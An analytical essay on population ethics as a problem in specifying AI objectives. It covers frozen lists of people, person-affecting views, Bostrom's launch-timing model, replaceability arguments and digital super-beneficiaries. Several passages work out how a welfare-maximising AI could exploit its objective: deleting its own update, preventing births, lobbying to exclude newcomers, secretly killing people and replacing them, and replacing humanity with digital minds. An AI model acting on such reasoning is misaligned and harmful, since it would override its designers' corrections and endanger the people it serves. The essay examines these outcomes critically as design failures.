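Dai argues that an AI with the second objective would turn itself into one with the third, because its later versions would otherwise serve different people. Freezing the list of people it serves makes the AI consistent over time, but Dai doubts that utilitarians would want the whole future to depend on who was alive at an arbitrary moment.

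Several people who replied to Dai were happy with the frozen list. One of them, wedrifid, pointed out that many people alive today care about future people, who would benefit from that concern. Mitchell Porter replied that only a badly programmed AI would freeze its list, because "current utility function" is ambiguous when the function changes over time. He seems right about a program that scores each year's events by the preferences of whoever is alive that year, since freezing the list would lower the score and the AI would have no reason to do it. But that objective counts everyone who will live from now on, so the AI again has an incentive to create easily satisfied people.

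Dai also mentions an approach from the economist Robin Hanson that would count everyone, including people who could exist but never will. Another commenter pointed out that giving equal weight to every logically possible set of preferences would leave the AI no basis for preferring one outcome to another, because each set has an exact opposite.

In Hibbard's design, the agent carries out the update whether or not its current objective favours doing so. But before then it could use up the medicine, prevent Dia's birth or, as Hibbard fears, delete the update from its program. Hibbard later proposes an agent that models its own program, partly to remove the conflict.

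### Letting members decide who joins

Updating the list also requires a rule about who can join. Hibbard suggests that the people on the list at one step decide by consensus whom to count as human at the next, so that new kinds of beings, created by novel means, can be included if they deserve to have their values represented. Infants could join immediately, because the agent uses its models of parents or guardians to rate futures for children too young to do so. As a result, a couple with six small children would control eight ratings.

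Existing members have a reason to keep others out, because everyone's rating has equal weight. If 60 of 100 members want the same thing and 50 newcomers who want something else join, the 60 go from a majority to 40% of the list. If consensus means that everyone must agree, a single hostile member can exclude all newcomers. If it means a majority, 51 members can exclude the children of the other 49. The AI would also gain by persuading members to turn away anyone who would compete with them for resources, because its current objective covers only existing members.

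A designer could admit every human at birth and hold a vote only on unfamiliar cases, such as digital copies of people. This would protect children from exclusion, but the AI would again have a reason to prevent their births.

### The philosophical case for leaving out possible people

Some philosophers think that leaving out possible people is right in itself, not just a way to stop an AI from gaming its score. On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome can be better or worse only by being better or worse for particular people. Grace (2018), in *Person-moment affecting views*, traces the usual version to two claims: one world can be better than another only if it is better for someone, and a world can't be better for a person than one in which that person never exists. Together they imply that when we compare two worlds, we should ignore anyone who exists in only one of them.

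The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up the attraction of counting only existing people in the 1970s, saying that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Public policy seems to follow the same principle. Broome points out that when a safer road saves people's lives, the total welfare of their future descendants will usually be far greater than their own, yet nobody counts it when deciding whether to build the road. Broome spent years arguing against this intuition and admits he still finds it attractive.

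The intuition is weaker when the new life would be bad. *"Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People"* (Frick, 2014) defends the *procreation asymmetry*, the view that there is a strong moral reason not to create someone whose life would not be worth living, but no moral reason to create someone just because their life would be worth living. Grace's rule captures only the second half of this view. An AI that ignores everyone who exists in only one of two outcomes will create a person with welfare −50 to give Ana an extra 0.01.

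The designer could patch the rule by counting new lives only when they are bad. Suppose 1,000 children are born, of whom 990 have a lifetime welfare of 60 and 10 have a lifetime welfare of −5. The AI would count the first group as 0 and the second as −50, for a net loss, even though the children's total welfare is 59,350. Like Sakamoto's ranking that puts negative lives first, this objective would lead the AI to oppose another generation unless people already alive wanted one enough to outweigh the loss.

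Frick denies that the asymmetry makes it wrong to have children, and argues that people who accept the asymmetry can still care about humanity's long-term survival. One reason to care might be that humanity is valuable in itself, regardless of the welfare of additional people. An AI that only adds up welfare would need a separate term in its objective to count that value.

### Who would exist anyway?

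A less extreme rule counts all beings who already exist or who will exist whatever we decide. Peter Singer called this the *prior-existence view* in *Practical Ethics* (1979). If 1,000 people will be born in fifty years whether or not the AI uses its polluting process, the harm to them counts in full.

Parfit's *non-identity problem* shows how little a person-affecting view may protect future people. In Parfit's example, a 14-year-old girl decides to have a child, who has a hard life that is still worth living. If she had waited until she was 21, she would have had a different child with a much better life. Meacham's *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations* gives the mother a welfare of 10 either way, the first child 5 and the second child 10. It seems clear that she should wait. But the mother is no better off if she waits, and neither child exists in both outcomes,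 so on a person-affecting view there seems to be nothing wrong with having a child at 14.

The same thing happens on a much larger scale with public policy. Which child a couple has depends on exactly when they conceive, so anything that changes where people live or when they come home from work will gradually change who is born. Parfit observed that a century or two after a major policy is adopted, almost nobody alive might be someone who would have existed without it. Suppose an AI can run down the world's resources in a way that adds 1 to the welfare of people alive now but leaves everyone born after 2200 at 10 instead of 60. If the choice also changes who all of those later people are, the AI counts no loss after 2200. The more an AI's choices affect the world, the fewer future people there are who will exist whatever it does, and the closer Singer's rule comes to Hibbard's fixed list.

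### Three outcomes that beat each other

Ignoring people who exist in only one of two outcomes also creates a logical problem. Suppose an AI can bring about any one of three outcomes, each with two people in it:

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1 | 1 | 2 | does not exist |
| Outcome 2 | does not exist | 1 | 2 |
| Outcome 3 | 2 | does not exist | 1 |

Only Q exists in both outcomes 1 and 2, and Q is better off in 1, so outcome 1 beats outcome 2. Only R exists in both 2 and 3, and R is better off in 2, so outcome 2 beats outcome 3. Only P exists in both 3 and 1, and P is better off in 3, so outcome 3 beats outcome 1.

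No numerical score can represent this cycle, because outcome 1 would need a higher score than outcome 2, outcome 2 a higher score than outcome 3, and outcome 3 a higher score than outcome 1. Hibbard notes that a utility function can express any preferences that are complete, meaning they compare every pair of outcomes, and transitive, which rules out cycles like this one.

A program could still compare the outcomes two at a time and keep the winner, but then the order of the comparisons would determine who exists. If it compares 1 and 2 first, it keeps 1 and then replaces it with 3. If it compares 2 and 3 first, it keeps 2 and then replaces it with 1.

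A program that keeps revising its plan could do worse. Suppose it plans outcome 1, and each revision uses resources, which lowers everyone's welfare by 0.1. It switches to outcome 3 because P gains 0.9, then to outcome 2 because R gains 0.9, and then back to outcome 1 because Q gains 0.9. P and Q now have welfare of 0.7 and 1.7 instead of 1 and 2, and the program still has the same reason to switch.

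A fixed list avoids the cycle, because the same people count in every comparison. If P, Q and R are not on the list, all three outcomes score the same. Singer's rule also gives a tie when all three outcomes are available, since nobody exists in all of them. But if only outcomes 1 and 2 are available, the rule ranks outcome 1 higher, because Q exists in both and is better off in outcome 1.

### How Meacham and Frick reply

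Meacham avoids the cycle by considering all the available options together. A person's *peak* is the highest welfare they have in any available outcome, counting outcomes in which they don't exist as 0. The harm in an outcome is the total amount by which the people in it fall short of their peaks, and an agent should choose an option that does the least harm. This produces the asymmetry. Creating a child with a life at 5 does no harm because she is at her peak, and not creating her does no harm because only the people in an outcome count towards its harm. Creating a child with a life at −5 does 5 units of harm, because her peak is the 0 she would have had by not existing.

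Applied to the cycle, with P, Q and R as three distinct people, Meacham's method gives these amounts of harm:

| Available options | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | |
| 2 and 3 | | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | | 0 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When all three outcomes are available, they tie, so the AI can choose any of them. The drawback is that outcome 1 beats outcome 2 only when outcome 3 is unavailable. This violates *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the principle that adding a third option shouldn't change how the first two compare. Frick also rejects a version of this principle, and uses that to block Parfit's argument that mere addition leads to the Repugnant Conclusion.

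Ordinary morality arguably violates the principle as well. Most people would say that a passer-by may either stay out of a burning building or run in and save one child, suffering serious burns. But if she could save two children and suffer the same burns, it would be wrong to save only one, although she would still be allowed to stay outside.

For an AI, a worse problem is that the method can favour an empty future. Meacham discusses a choice between three options. In the first, three future people live at welfare levels 1, 2 and 3. In the second, the same three people all live at level 2, and in the third, nobody exists. The first option does 1 unit of harm because the first person could have had 2, and the second does 1 unit because the third person could have had 3. The empty future does no harm, so it appears obligatory.

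A powerful AI would have far more than three options, and for nearly everyone who might live, some option would make that person's life a little better. Suppose 1,000 future people would each have a welfare of 60 but could each have had 61 in some other outcome. Each person's one-unit loss counts as harm, for a total of 1,000 units, so the AI would prevent all their births if doing so caused less than 1,000 units of harm to people alive now.

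Meacham answers the non-identity problem by changing who counts as the same person for moral purposes. The method pairs as many people as possible across outcomes, even if they would have different parents or genes. The girl's first child is then paired with the child she would have had at 21, and having the first child does 5 units of harm. This gives the answer most people want, but it weakens the original argument for person-affecting views, which was that an outcome is better only if it is better for some particular person.

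Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, compares having children to making promises. If you make a promise, you have a reason to keep it, and you shouldn't make one that you know you will break. But you have no reason to make promises just so that you can keep them. On Frick's view, the reason to give people good lives likewise depends on their existing. To deal with the non-identity problem, Frick adds a selection requirement, under which someone who is going to have a child anyway should choose the child who would have the better life.

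Critics doubt that the analogy can explain the asymmetry. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, find Frick's account more plausible than earlier ones but object to how it explains the asymmetry. The essay *Against Conditional Beneficence* argues that Frick conflates two distinctions between kinds of reasons.

Even if Frick's theory is right, it would be hard to turn into an objective. Frick thinks earlier philosophers were wrong to treat welfare as something to promote, which is how a welfare-maximizing AI treats it.

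### Gambling with everyone's lives

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) shows what can follow from counting only people alive today. Bostrom asks when humanity should launch an AI far more capable than people, if the launch might kill everyone but might also lead to cures for ageing and disease. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, and notes that about 170,000 people already die every day.

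In the simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left. A successful launch reduces everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the threshold falls to 33%.

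Waiting may be better than launching at once because safety research can reduce the risk, but people keep dying in the meantime. The table shows the best delay if research cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumptions | Initial risk of 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | no delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
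| Future years discounted at 3% | no delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 17.4 years |
| Life after launch twice as good | no delay | no delay | 6.7 years | 12.8 years |
| Extra years worth less in longer lives | no delay | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 14.1 years |

Bostrom's formulas also show how much risk is left when the wait is over. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which research reduces the risk. In the version without discounting, it is best to launch when the risk has fallen to

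(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the launch goes ahead with about a 19% chance of killing everyone, whether the risk starts at 50% or 80%. The higher initial risk only makes the wait longer. If research cuts the risk by 50% a year, the figure is about 3%, and if it cuts the risk by only 1% a year, the figure is about 69%.

Bostrom then makes his model more realistic. Safety research may speed up once researchers can study the finished system, so in many versions the best plan is to develop it quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full use. Giving priority to the worse-off favours an earlier launch, because old and sick people have less time to wait. But if years beyond about 70 added little to a life, the best launch date would be much later. Bostrom rejects that idea, arguing that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because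 of illness and loneliness.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work, does not recommend any particular policy, and lists many ways an attempted pause could backfire. In the online discussion of the paper, he added that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, though it might be one part of a more plausible view.

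The main criticism of the model is that it treats human extinction as no worse than the deaths of the people alive at the time. According to a footnote, the risk could equally stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A 50% chance that everyone dies then counts the same as a certainty that half of all people die, although humanity would survive in the second case. The answer could be very different if future generations counted. Bostrom cites his earlier work showing that even very long delays can then be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who value only their own survival should accept a higher risk.

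One critic in the online discussion imagined earlier generations using the same reasoning. Suppose people in 1800 had 30 years left on average and could take a gamble with a 5% chance of giving them 1,400 years and a 95% chance of killing everyone. The gamble would raise their expected remaining life from 30 years to 70, so by this standard they should have taken it, even though almost certainly nobody would then be alive today.

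The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's paper also leaves out consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should have to agree before anyone takes such a step, and doubts that many people would accept even a 1% risk of extinction for a very long life. Bostrom considers people's concern for their relatives, but argues that it roughly cancels out because the young and the old care about each other. This covers only relatives who are alive now. Haggstrom says he also cares about future generations, a concern the model leaves out.

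How much difference this would make is unclear. Bostrom replied in the discussion that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on future generations, and a commenter who agreed with him cited a survey in which people, when asked in a simple way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. The first critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. He suggested asking politicians how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died, and was confident that nearly all would call it a catastrophe. An AI that counted only the welfare of people already alive would count their disappointment as the only loss.

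## Does the objective permit killing people and replacing them with happier ones?

An AI that counted only people already alive would gain nothing by killing Ben to make room for someone else, because the newcomer's welfare wouldn't count. But a plain sum of welfare that counts new people in full permits killing someone and replacing them when the new life adds as much as the death takes away, and requires it when the new life adds more.

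Suppose Ben has 40 years ahead of him at a welfare of 5, so his death costs 200 units. If it makes room for a child whose whole life will be worth 200, the total stays the same. Let *F* be the welfare Ben has left, *G* the newcomer's lifetime welfare and *S* whatever everyone else loses. The AI gains when

*G* > *F* + *S*

The formula has no term for the death itself. It also compares the newcomer's whole life with only the remaining years of the person killed, so the newcomer doesn't need to be happier. Suppose Ana is 60 and would live another 20 years at 8 units of welfare a year, for a total of 160. A child who lives 80 years at 5 units a year adds 400. Replacing Ana with the child would therefore count as a gain of 240 units, even though the child would be much less happy each year.

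If there is room for both, the AI produces more total welfare by keeping Ana alive and adding the child. Killing Ana raises the total only when something scarce, such as land or energy, means the child can't exist unless she dies. In that situation, the AI can even raise the total by creating people it plans to kill. Suppose a place in a small settlement can support one person at a time, and each person's welfare is 8 a year until age 50 and 5 a year from then until 80. Over 400 years, five full lives add up to 2,750, while eight lives that end at 50 add up to 3,200. Averaging welfare over whole lives gets this case right, since a full life scores 550 and a short one 400, but it also favours killing if the newcomers are happy enough.

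### Singer's replaceable animals

Philosophers have mostly debated replacement in the case of farm animals. Singer discusses it in *Taking Life*, a chapter of *Practical Ethics* that the National Humanities Center put online in 2011. The *replaceability argument*, as he calls it, holds that someone who kills an animal can make up for it by breeding another whose life will be as pleasant as the first one's would have been. Defenders of meat-eating, including the food writer Michael Pollan, have revived the argument from time to time. Utilitarians have to take it seriously if they hold the total view, but not if they hold the prior-existence view. Singer once tentatively suggested applying the total view to beings without self-consciousness and the prior-existence view to self-conscious beings, but he dropped the idea in the book's second edition.

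*The Replaceability Argument in the Ethics of Animal Husbandry* separates two claims, either of which can support the argument. The first is that the animal is better off with a short, happy life than with none. This can't justify killing Ben, who would have existed anyway, but it does apply to the settlers who die at 50. The second is that the world gains more from the new animal than the old one loses, and this applies to anyone. The second claim is enough for an AI that maximizes a sum.

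*Against Animal Replaceability* offers a way to reject replacement while keeping the total view. It argues that a new animal's life is a consequence of killing one animal and then breeding another, not of the killing alone, so it can't compensate for the killing. That may work for someone who judges acts one at a time. But an AI that plans ahead scores whole plans, so its score for killing Ben and then creating a child includes the value of the child's life. Scoring each step separately would also make the AI reject useful plans such as surgery, where the first cut only injures the patient and the benefit depends on what the surgeon does next.

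### Secret killings and much happier newcomers

Another reply is that Ben wants to go on living. On what Singer calls the "debit" view, creating a being with preferences is like taking on a debt, and satisfying those preferences cancels it. Killing Ben leaves his debt outstanding, and creating a new person with an equally good life doesn't cancel it. In a response to commentators on the National Humanities Center's site (2011), Singer wrote that this is enough to defeat the replaceability argument, in which the new life is only as good as the one it replaces. But he agreed that credits can outweigh debits, so the debit view doesn't show that killing one being to make way for a much happier one is always wrong.

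Dropping the credits would close that gap. But then no new life could be better than neutral, and most would be worse, because nearly everyone dies with some preferences unsatisfied. Human extinction would look like an improvement, and Singer rejected the view for that reason. The debit view also gives infants little protection against being replaced, because they don't yet have preferences about their future.

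Utilitarians also point out that killing frightens the living. The formula already includes this fear as *S*, but like the ratings in Hibbard's design, it protects Ben only if other people find out.

A designer could instead subtract a fixed amount for each death. The table shows how the AI's score changes if it kills Ben, who has 200 units of welfare left, and creates someone in his place. It assumes a loss of 300 from fear if people find out, a loss of 150 for Ben's thwarted wish to live, and a fixed penalty of 500 per death.

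| What the AI counts besides lost welfare | Newcomer at 200, killing known | Newcomer at 200, killing secret | Newcomer at 1,000, killing secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people's fear | −300 | 0 | +800 |
| Fear and Ben's wish to live | −450 | −150 | +650 |
| Fear and a charge for each death | −800 | −500 | +300 |

Every version permits the killing in the last column. A charge of more than 800 would prevent it. Without discounting, however, the charge for Ben's own death cancels out, as Cal's did, so only the charge for the newcomer's eventual death deters the AI. If the newcomer is a machine that never dies, the charge does not protect Ben.

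If the AI replaces everyone at once, the fear that killing causes among survivors is no longer a reason against it, because there are no survivors. In Knutsson's version, the new beings might be genetically modified animals or sentient machines, and the future need contain only slightly more wellbeing than it would have without the replacement. Defenders of the total view can reply that mass killing almost never has good results in practice, but people who want to minimize suffering can say the same about destroying the world.

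### Minds that get more out of the same resources

If an AI can only replace people with other humans, the welfare it can gain is limited by how much human welfare varies. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that machines could remove that limit. They assume that a suitably designed AI could be conscious, and they call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing a *super-beneficiary*. The term is a politer name for the philosopher Robert Nozick's *utility monster*, which gains so much from every sacrifice others make that utilitarianism seems to require giving it everything.

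In one of their illustrations, the energy that sustains a human for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, so Ben's share of energy would support 120 of them. If each were as happy as Ben, then over the 40 years he has left they would have 24,000 units of welfare to his 200. To protect him, the penalty for killing would have to be at least 23,800. If the AI applied that penalty to every death without discounting, it would also try to prevent the birth of every human child, since each child will eventually die and even 80 years at 8 units a year comes to 640.

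Shulman and Bostrom give several other reasons to expect such minds. Software is easy to copy, so their numbers could grow very quickly. They could also be happier than people. Evolution may have made pain more intense than pleasure, because an injury can end an animal's chances of reproducing within seconds, while no single meal improves them nearly as much. Engineers could design minds without that imbalance. If welfare means getting what one wants, they could build minds with desires that are very easy to satisfy, such as a desire that the universe contain at least fourteen stars. An AI told to satisfy as many preferences as possible might replace Ben with programs like that.

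Not all of these advantages multiply. A digital mind might think thousands of times faster than a person, but running it faster takes more hardware, so speed mostly lets one individual use more resources rather than producing more welfare per unit of resources. It is also uncertain whether machines can have any welfare, and an AI that wrongly believed they could might replace happy people with machines that have none.

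The new minds would not be safe from replacement either. A company can delete a digital mind and immediately load the newest version onto the same hardware, whereas a new human takes nine months to produce and starts as a baby. Shulman and Bostrom think economic pressure could lead to very frequent deletion. If death is bad in itself, frequent deletion adds a lot of badness per year of life. Adding a penalty for deaths to the objective might not help, because it is unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice, and so whether deleting one of the two is a death.

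Shulman and Bostrom write that, from a simple utilitarian perspective, once digital super-beneficiaries exist, people should hand over everything and let humanity perish if it is no longer useful. Counting only the welfare of those who already exist doesn't avoid this conclusion, because by then the digital minds exist too. Shulman and Bostrom instead prefer giving 99.99% of resources to digital minds and 0.01% to humans. On the total view, that is about 99.99% as good as giving digital minds everything, and humans might get more than 90% of what they could want because the economy would be so much bigger. But an AI that maximizes total welfare would still take the last 0.01%, so someone would have to build the compromise into its objective or enforce it from outside. Shulman and Bostrom regard keeping such a deal stable as the harder problem.

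### Would a different ranking save humanity?

Hardly any objectives would permit killing people and replacing them with happier ones, according to *Group prioritarianism* (Hong, 2024). *Group prioritarianism* considers replacing one happy human with ten digital minds that use the same resources and each have 100 times as much wellbeing. The table starts with 100 humans, each with a welfare of 1, and applies several rankings.

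| Ranking | 100 humans | One replaced | All replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 100 | 1,099 | 100,000 |
| Average | 1 | 10.1 | 100 |
| Sum of square roots | 100 | 199 | 10,000 |
| Sum with a critical level of 0.5 | 50 | 1,044.5 | 99,500 |
| Sum that ignores welfare above 1 | 100 | 109 | 1,000 |

Each replacement raises every score, so a world with no humans ranks highest. A critical level far above the digital minds' welfare would prevent this result, but it would favour having nobody at all. In the abstract, Hong states the result for every available welfare-based ranking, but the paper makes an exception for a strict person-affecting view. On that view, a world of new minds is neither better nor worse than a world of humans, because the two can't be compared.

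The argument also depends on consequentialism, and Hong grants that there may be good non-consequentialist reasons not to replace humanity. Nobody dies in Hong's comparison, because the missing humans are never born. An AI that started from today's population would have to count the lives it cut short, but the gain would still outweigh that loss, since the comparison values a whole human life at 1 and its replacements at 1,000.

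Hong's alternative, Group Prioritarianism, applies a concave function to groups instead of individuals:

O = g(wₛ) + g(wₕ)

Here *wₛ* is the total welfare of the digital minds, *wₕ* is the total welfare of humans, and *g* is the concave function. The more welfare the digital minds already have, the less another unit for them adds to the objective, so at some point a unit for humans adds more. If *g* is the square root and the digital minds are 1,000 times as efficient, the best split gives humans about 0.1% of resources. If they are 10,000 times as efficient, it gives humans about 0.01%, the same share as in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise. If *g* is the logarithm, each group gets half.

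Humanity's share therefore depends almost entirely on the curve. If *g* raises welfare to the power 0.9 instead of 0.5, humans get about one part in 10²⁷ of the resources. Even the square root protects them only slightly. With 100 units of resources, the best split scores 316.39, while giving the machines everything scores 316.23. If getting rid of humans made the machines more than 0.1% more efficient, for example by freeing them from looking after a human reserve, the AI would score higher without humans.

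That calculation still counts humanity as zero after it has died out. Because Hong also holds that populations containing different groups can't be compared, the choice between excluding the dead and counting them as zero arises again for species. If an extinct group is excluded, a world of machines alone is no longer worse than one shared with humans.

Hong rules out those comparisons because they would let oppression count as an improvement. Suppose a group has a total welfare of 1,000, which gives a score of about 31.6 with the square root. If someone slightly oppresses the bald members, so that they become a separate group with 499 while the rest have 500, the score rises to about 44.7. Hong thinks it ridiculous that this could make the world better, but declaring the two worlds incomparable means the oppression doesn't make the world worse either. The AI can start the replacement for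 a similar reason. Creating the first digital minds adds a group, so the result is neither better nor worse than a world of humans alone. Once those minds exist, moving 99.9% of resources to them counts as an improvement.

### Does protecting humanity protect Ben?

Group Prioritarianism doesn't protect individual people. Humans enter the formula only through their total welfare, so killing Ben, who has 200 units left, and replacing him with a child at 400 raises *wₕ* and the score. Within the group, the rule is the same as the total view. Hong suggests that the formula could combine a group's welfare in other ways, but a group average would have the problems that averages have elsewhere.

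The best split could require killing. Hong is considering the resources of the whole universe, and 0.1% of those might be plenty. But suppose an AI controls only the Earth, whose resources can support eight billion people. A 0.1% share would support eight million at the same standard of living. The formula doesn't account for how the other 7.992 billion disappear or which people remain.

Treating each person as a separate group would give individuals more weight, but as Hong points out, this turns the view back into the ordinary sum of concave values, which favours replacement. Hong thinks humans and super-beneficiaries are separate groups because the difference between them explains why one is so much better off. That seems reasonable for two kinds of being, but it is harder to apply if, as Shulman and Bostrom expect, some digital minds differ more from one another than a human mind does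 from a cat's. An AI could design each new mind to belong to a new group, and then replacing humans with such minds would not count as making the world worse. Hong replies that creating so many groups isn't really in anyone's power, since it would require treating each one completely differently, but a very capable AI might manage it.

### The badness of dying and the loss of a future

People who agree that human extinction would be terrible may have different reasons. They may be thinking of the pain of dying and the lives cut short, or of everything that would be missing afterwards. If something replaced humanity, those lives would still be cut short, but the replacement might make up for what would otherwise be missing.

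| | Nobody comes after | Happier minds come after |
|---|---|---|
| The AI kills everyone | deaths and a lost future | deaths |
| People freely choose to have no children | a lost future | neither |

This table counts a future as lost only if its welfare is lost. On that assumption, the deaths of living people are a tiny part of the loss that the total view counts in an extinction. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated in 1983 that 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity lasted another 10 million years. At 400 units each, their lives would contain 125,000 times as much welfare as eight billion living people might have left at 200 units each. An AI persuaded by this argument would work very hard to prevent an extinction that left the Earth empty. But if machines would supply the same future welfare, the AI would lose nearly all of this reason to prevent human extinction, and if they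 would supply more, the argument would favor replacing people.

People who think only the deaths are bad would object to any killing, however happy the successors. They would not object to the bottom row, even if an AI had used honest arguments to persuade people to stop having children. Others think extinction would destroy things besides welfare, such as unfinished scientific work or traditions that matter to people. These would be reasons to want humanity in particular to continue, but an objective that only adds up welfare leaves them out.

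Disagreement about replacement can go unnoticed because people use the word "human" in different senses. Some philosophers use it to include any descendants of comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. AI Frontiers notes that Bostrom's former institute at Oxford sometimes distinguished threats to all intelligent life that originated on Earth from threats to humans. If an AI replaced everyone with happy machines, that could be a catastrophe for humans but not for intelligent life that originated on Earth.

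### Who would accept being replaced?

Some people would accept such a replacement. The computer scientist Rich Sutton has said that human extinction would be OK if humans were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) describes the writer Dan Faggella as arguing that people have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro no longer agrees but still finds such arguments compelling, on the grounds that nothing about human bodies or brains guarantees that humans will always be superior to machines.

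The best case for accepting replacement comes from impartiality. If a machine can be happy, it is hard to say why its happiness should matter less than a person's just because the machine is made of something different. Shulman and Bostrom, who want to keep a place for humans, warn that many past arguments for privileging one's own kind served to justify oppression. This is a strong reason to count machines' welfare if they have any, but a much weaker reason to kill anyone for their sake. Being impartial about how much someone's welfare matters doesn't require treating them as replaceable.

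AI Frontiers argues that utilitarians in AI companies are more dangerous than people who openly welcome human extinction, because their view sounds compassionate. On this argument, they could pose a threat without wanting extinction, simply by accepting some risk of it for a much happier future. It cites the researcher Andrew Critch's estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction because AI would be morally superior, and about 5% because AI would be fitter to survive. Maximizing total welfare does favour replacement under the conditions Shulman and Bostrom describe, but their own compromise shows that people can take total welfare seriously without wanting to maximize it no matter what is lost.

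Replacement could also happen without mass killing. Torres (2026), in *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics*, worries that if governments grant AI systems moral standing, utilitarians could use it to justify putting human needs second. Shulman and Bostrom show how ordinary policies could have this effect. If digital minds were entitled to an equal basic income and could copy themselves freely, each share would fall below what a human needs to live. They suggest limits on copying, and note that people would probably accept similar limits on reproduction if humans could have a baby every few minutes.

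The critics also disagree about what counts as replacement. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) objects that the usual label covers only people who want AI to inherit the world. Many others in Silicon Valley reject that goal and hope to become digital themselves by uploading their minds to computers. Philosophers have long asked whether someone like Ben would survive this or die and leave a copy behind. An AI that maximizes total welfare has no reason to distinguish the two, because if the upload is happier than Ben would have been, the total rises by the same amount either way.

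AI Frontiers instead proposes *Eigenism*, a view on which each person's concern for others depends on how closely connected they are. This could protect Ben. If the AI gave unfamiliar digital minds a thousandth of his weight, the 24,000 units from the earlier example would count as 24, well below his 200. But if the minds were a million times as efficient as Ben, the gain would count as 200,000, and the AI would replace him. The designer would also have to decide whose connections the AI should use. Shulman and Bostrom observe that people may have closer ties to the AI systems they work with than to human strangers far away, so an AI that weighted welfare by connection could protect someone's digital assistant at a stranger's expense.

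## Can uncertainty, fixed prohibitions or human decisions avoid the choice?

A designer who can't find an acceptable value for the dead and the unborn might try to avoid choosing one. The AI could stay uncertain between several rules, obey fixed prohibitions even when breaking them would raise its score, or leave decisions about births and deaths to people.

### Leaving some outcomes unranked

*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have an objective that ranks every outcome. Theorems like Arrhenius's show that any such ranking of populations violates at least one principle that most people accept. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to pick one of these violations and build it into an AI while experts and the public disagree so much. The argument also applies to much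 weaker systems, such as software that allocates doctors' time, which already trades off some patients' years of life against other patients' health or fertility.

Eckersley's first proposal is a *partial order*, in which the AI may judge one outcome better than another, judge them equally good, or leave them unranked. Suppose three principles require that B is better than A, C is better than B, and A is better than C. No complete ranking can satisfy all three. Eckersley proves that the AI must leave at least two pairs in any such cycle unranked. If it left only A and C unranked, it would still judge B better than A and C better than B, which together imply that C is better than A.

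As with a range of critical levels, the AI could rank outcomes only when several rules give the same ranking. Suppose it is unsure whether to count a dead person at 0 or at −10. If Cal's welfare is 2, his death is a loss at both values. If it is −3, his death is a gain if the dead count at 0 but a loss if they count at −10, so the AI can't rank the outcomes. If it is −12, his death is a gain at both values, so the uncertainty doesn't protect him.

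Eckersley lists several things an AI could do when it can't rank its options:

- do nothing
- ask a human
- choose at random
- search for an action that is clearly better
- treat the options as equally good
- do research to break the tie, if it is capable enough

Eckersley admits that none of these is ideal. If Cal is at −3, an AI that chose at random between killing him and leaving him alone would kill him half the time. Doing nothing is safer if he is healthy, but lets him die if he has pneumonia. The designer still has to choose the fallback, and that choice determines who lives among people between −10 and 0.

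The second proposal, which gives the AI a probability that one outcome is better than another, doesn't escape the theorems either. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the three principles above, so the chances of breaking each one add up to at least 100%, and the largest must be at least a third. In general, if *n* principles form a cycle, the largest chance must be at least 1/*n*.

An AI that assigns probabilities to the competing principles could take the action most likely to be best if its probability exceeds the runner-up's by a set margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. It could also choose at random among actions that are likely enough to be best, so that its mistakes don't always favour the same principle. Both methods ignore how much is at stake. Suppose the AI is 60% sure that killing Cal would be slightly better and 40% sure that it would be far worse. If the required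 margin is 10 percentage points, the first method lets the AI kill him, because the gap is 20 points.

Eckersley conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives won't try to disempower others unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives. This seems doubtful if the AI is uncertain only between rules that agree. In Hong's example of replacing people with digital minds, the sum, the average and the critical-level view all favoured replacing everyone, so an AI unsure which of the three was right would still favour replacing everyone.

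### When one theory outweighs the others

An AI could take account of the stakes by calculating each outcome's *expected moral value*. It would multiply the value each theory gives the outcome by the probability that the theory is true, then add the results. *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) shows that this method tends to favour the total view when many people are involved.

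In their small example, population A has 4 people with an average welfare of 50, and population B has 16 people with an average of 25. The totals are 200 and 400. If the AI thinks the total and average views are equally likely, the expected advantage of B is

½ × (25 − 50) + ½ × (400 − 200) = 87.5

so it chooses B. But this assumes that one unit of average welfare matters as much as one unit of total welfare, and neither theory tells us that. If the AI multiplies the average view's numbers by a million, A wins easily.

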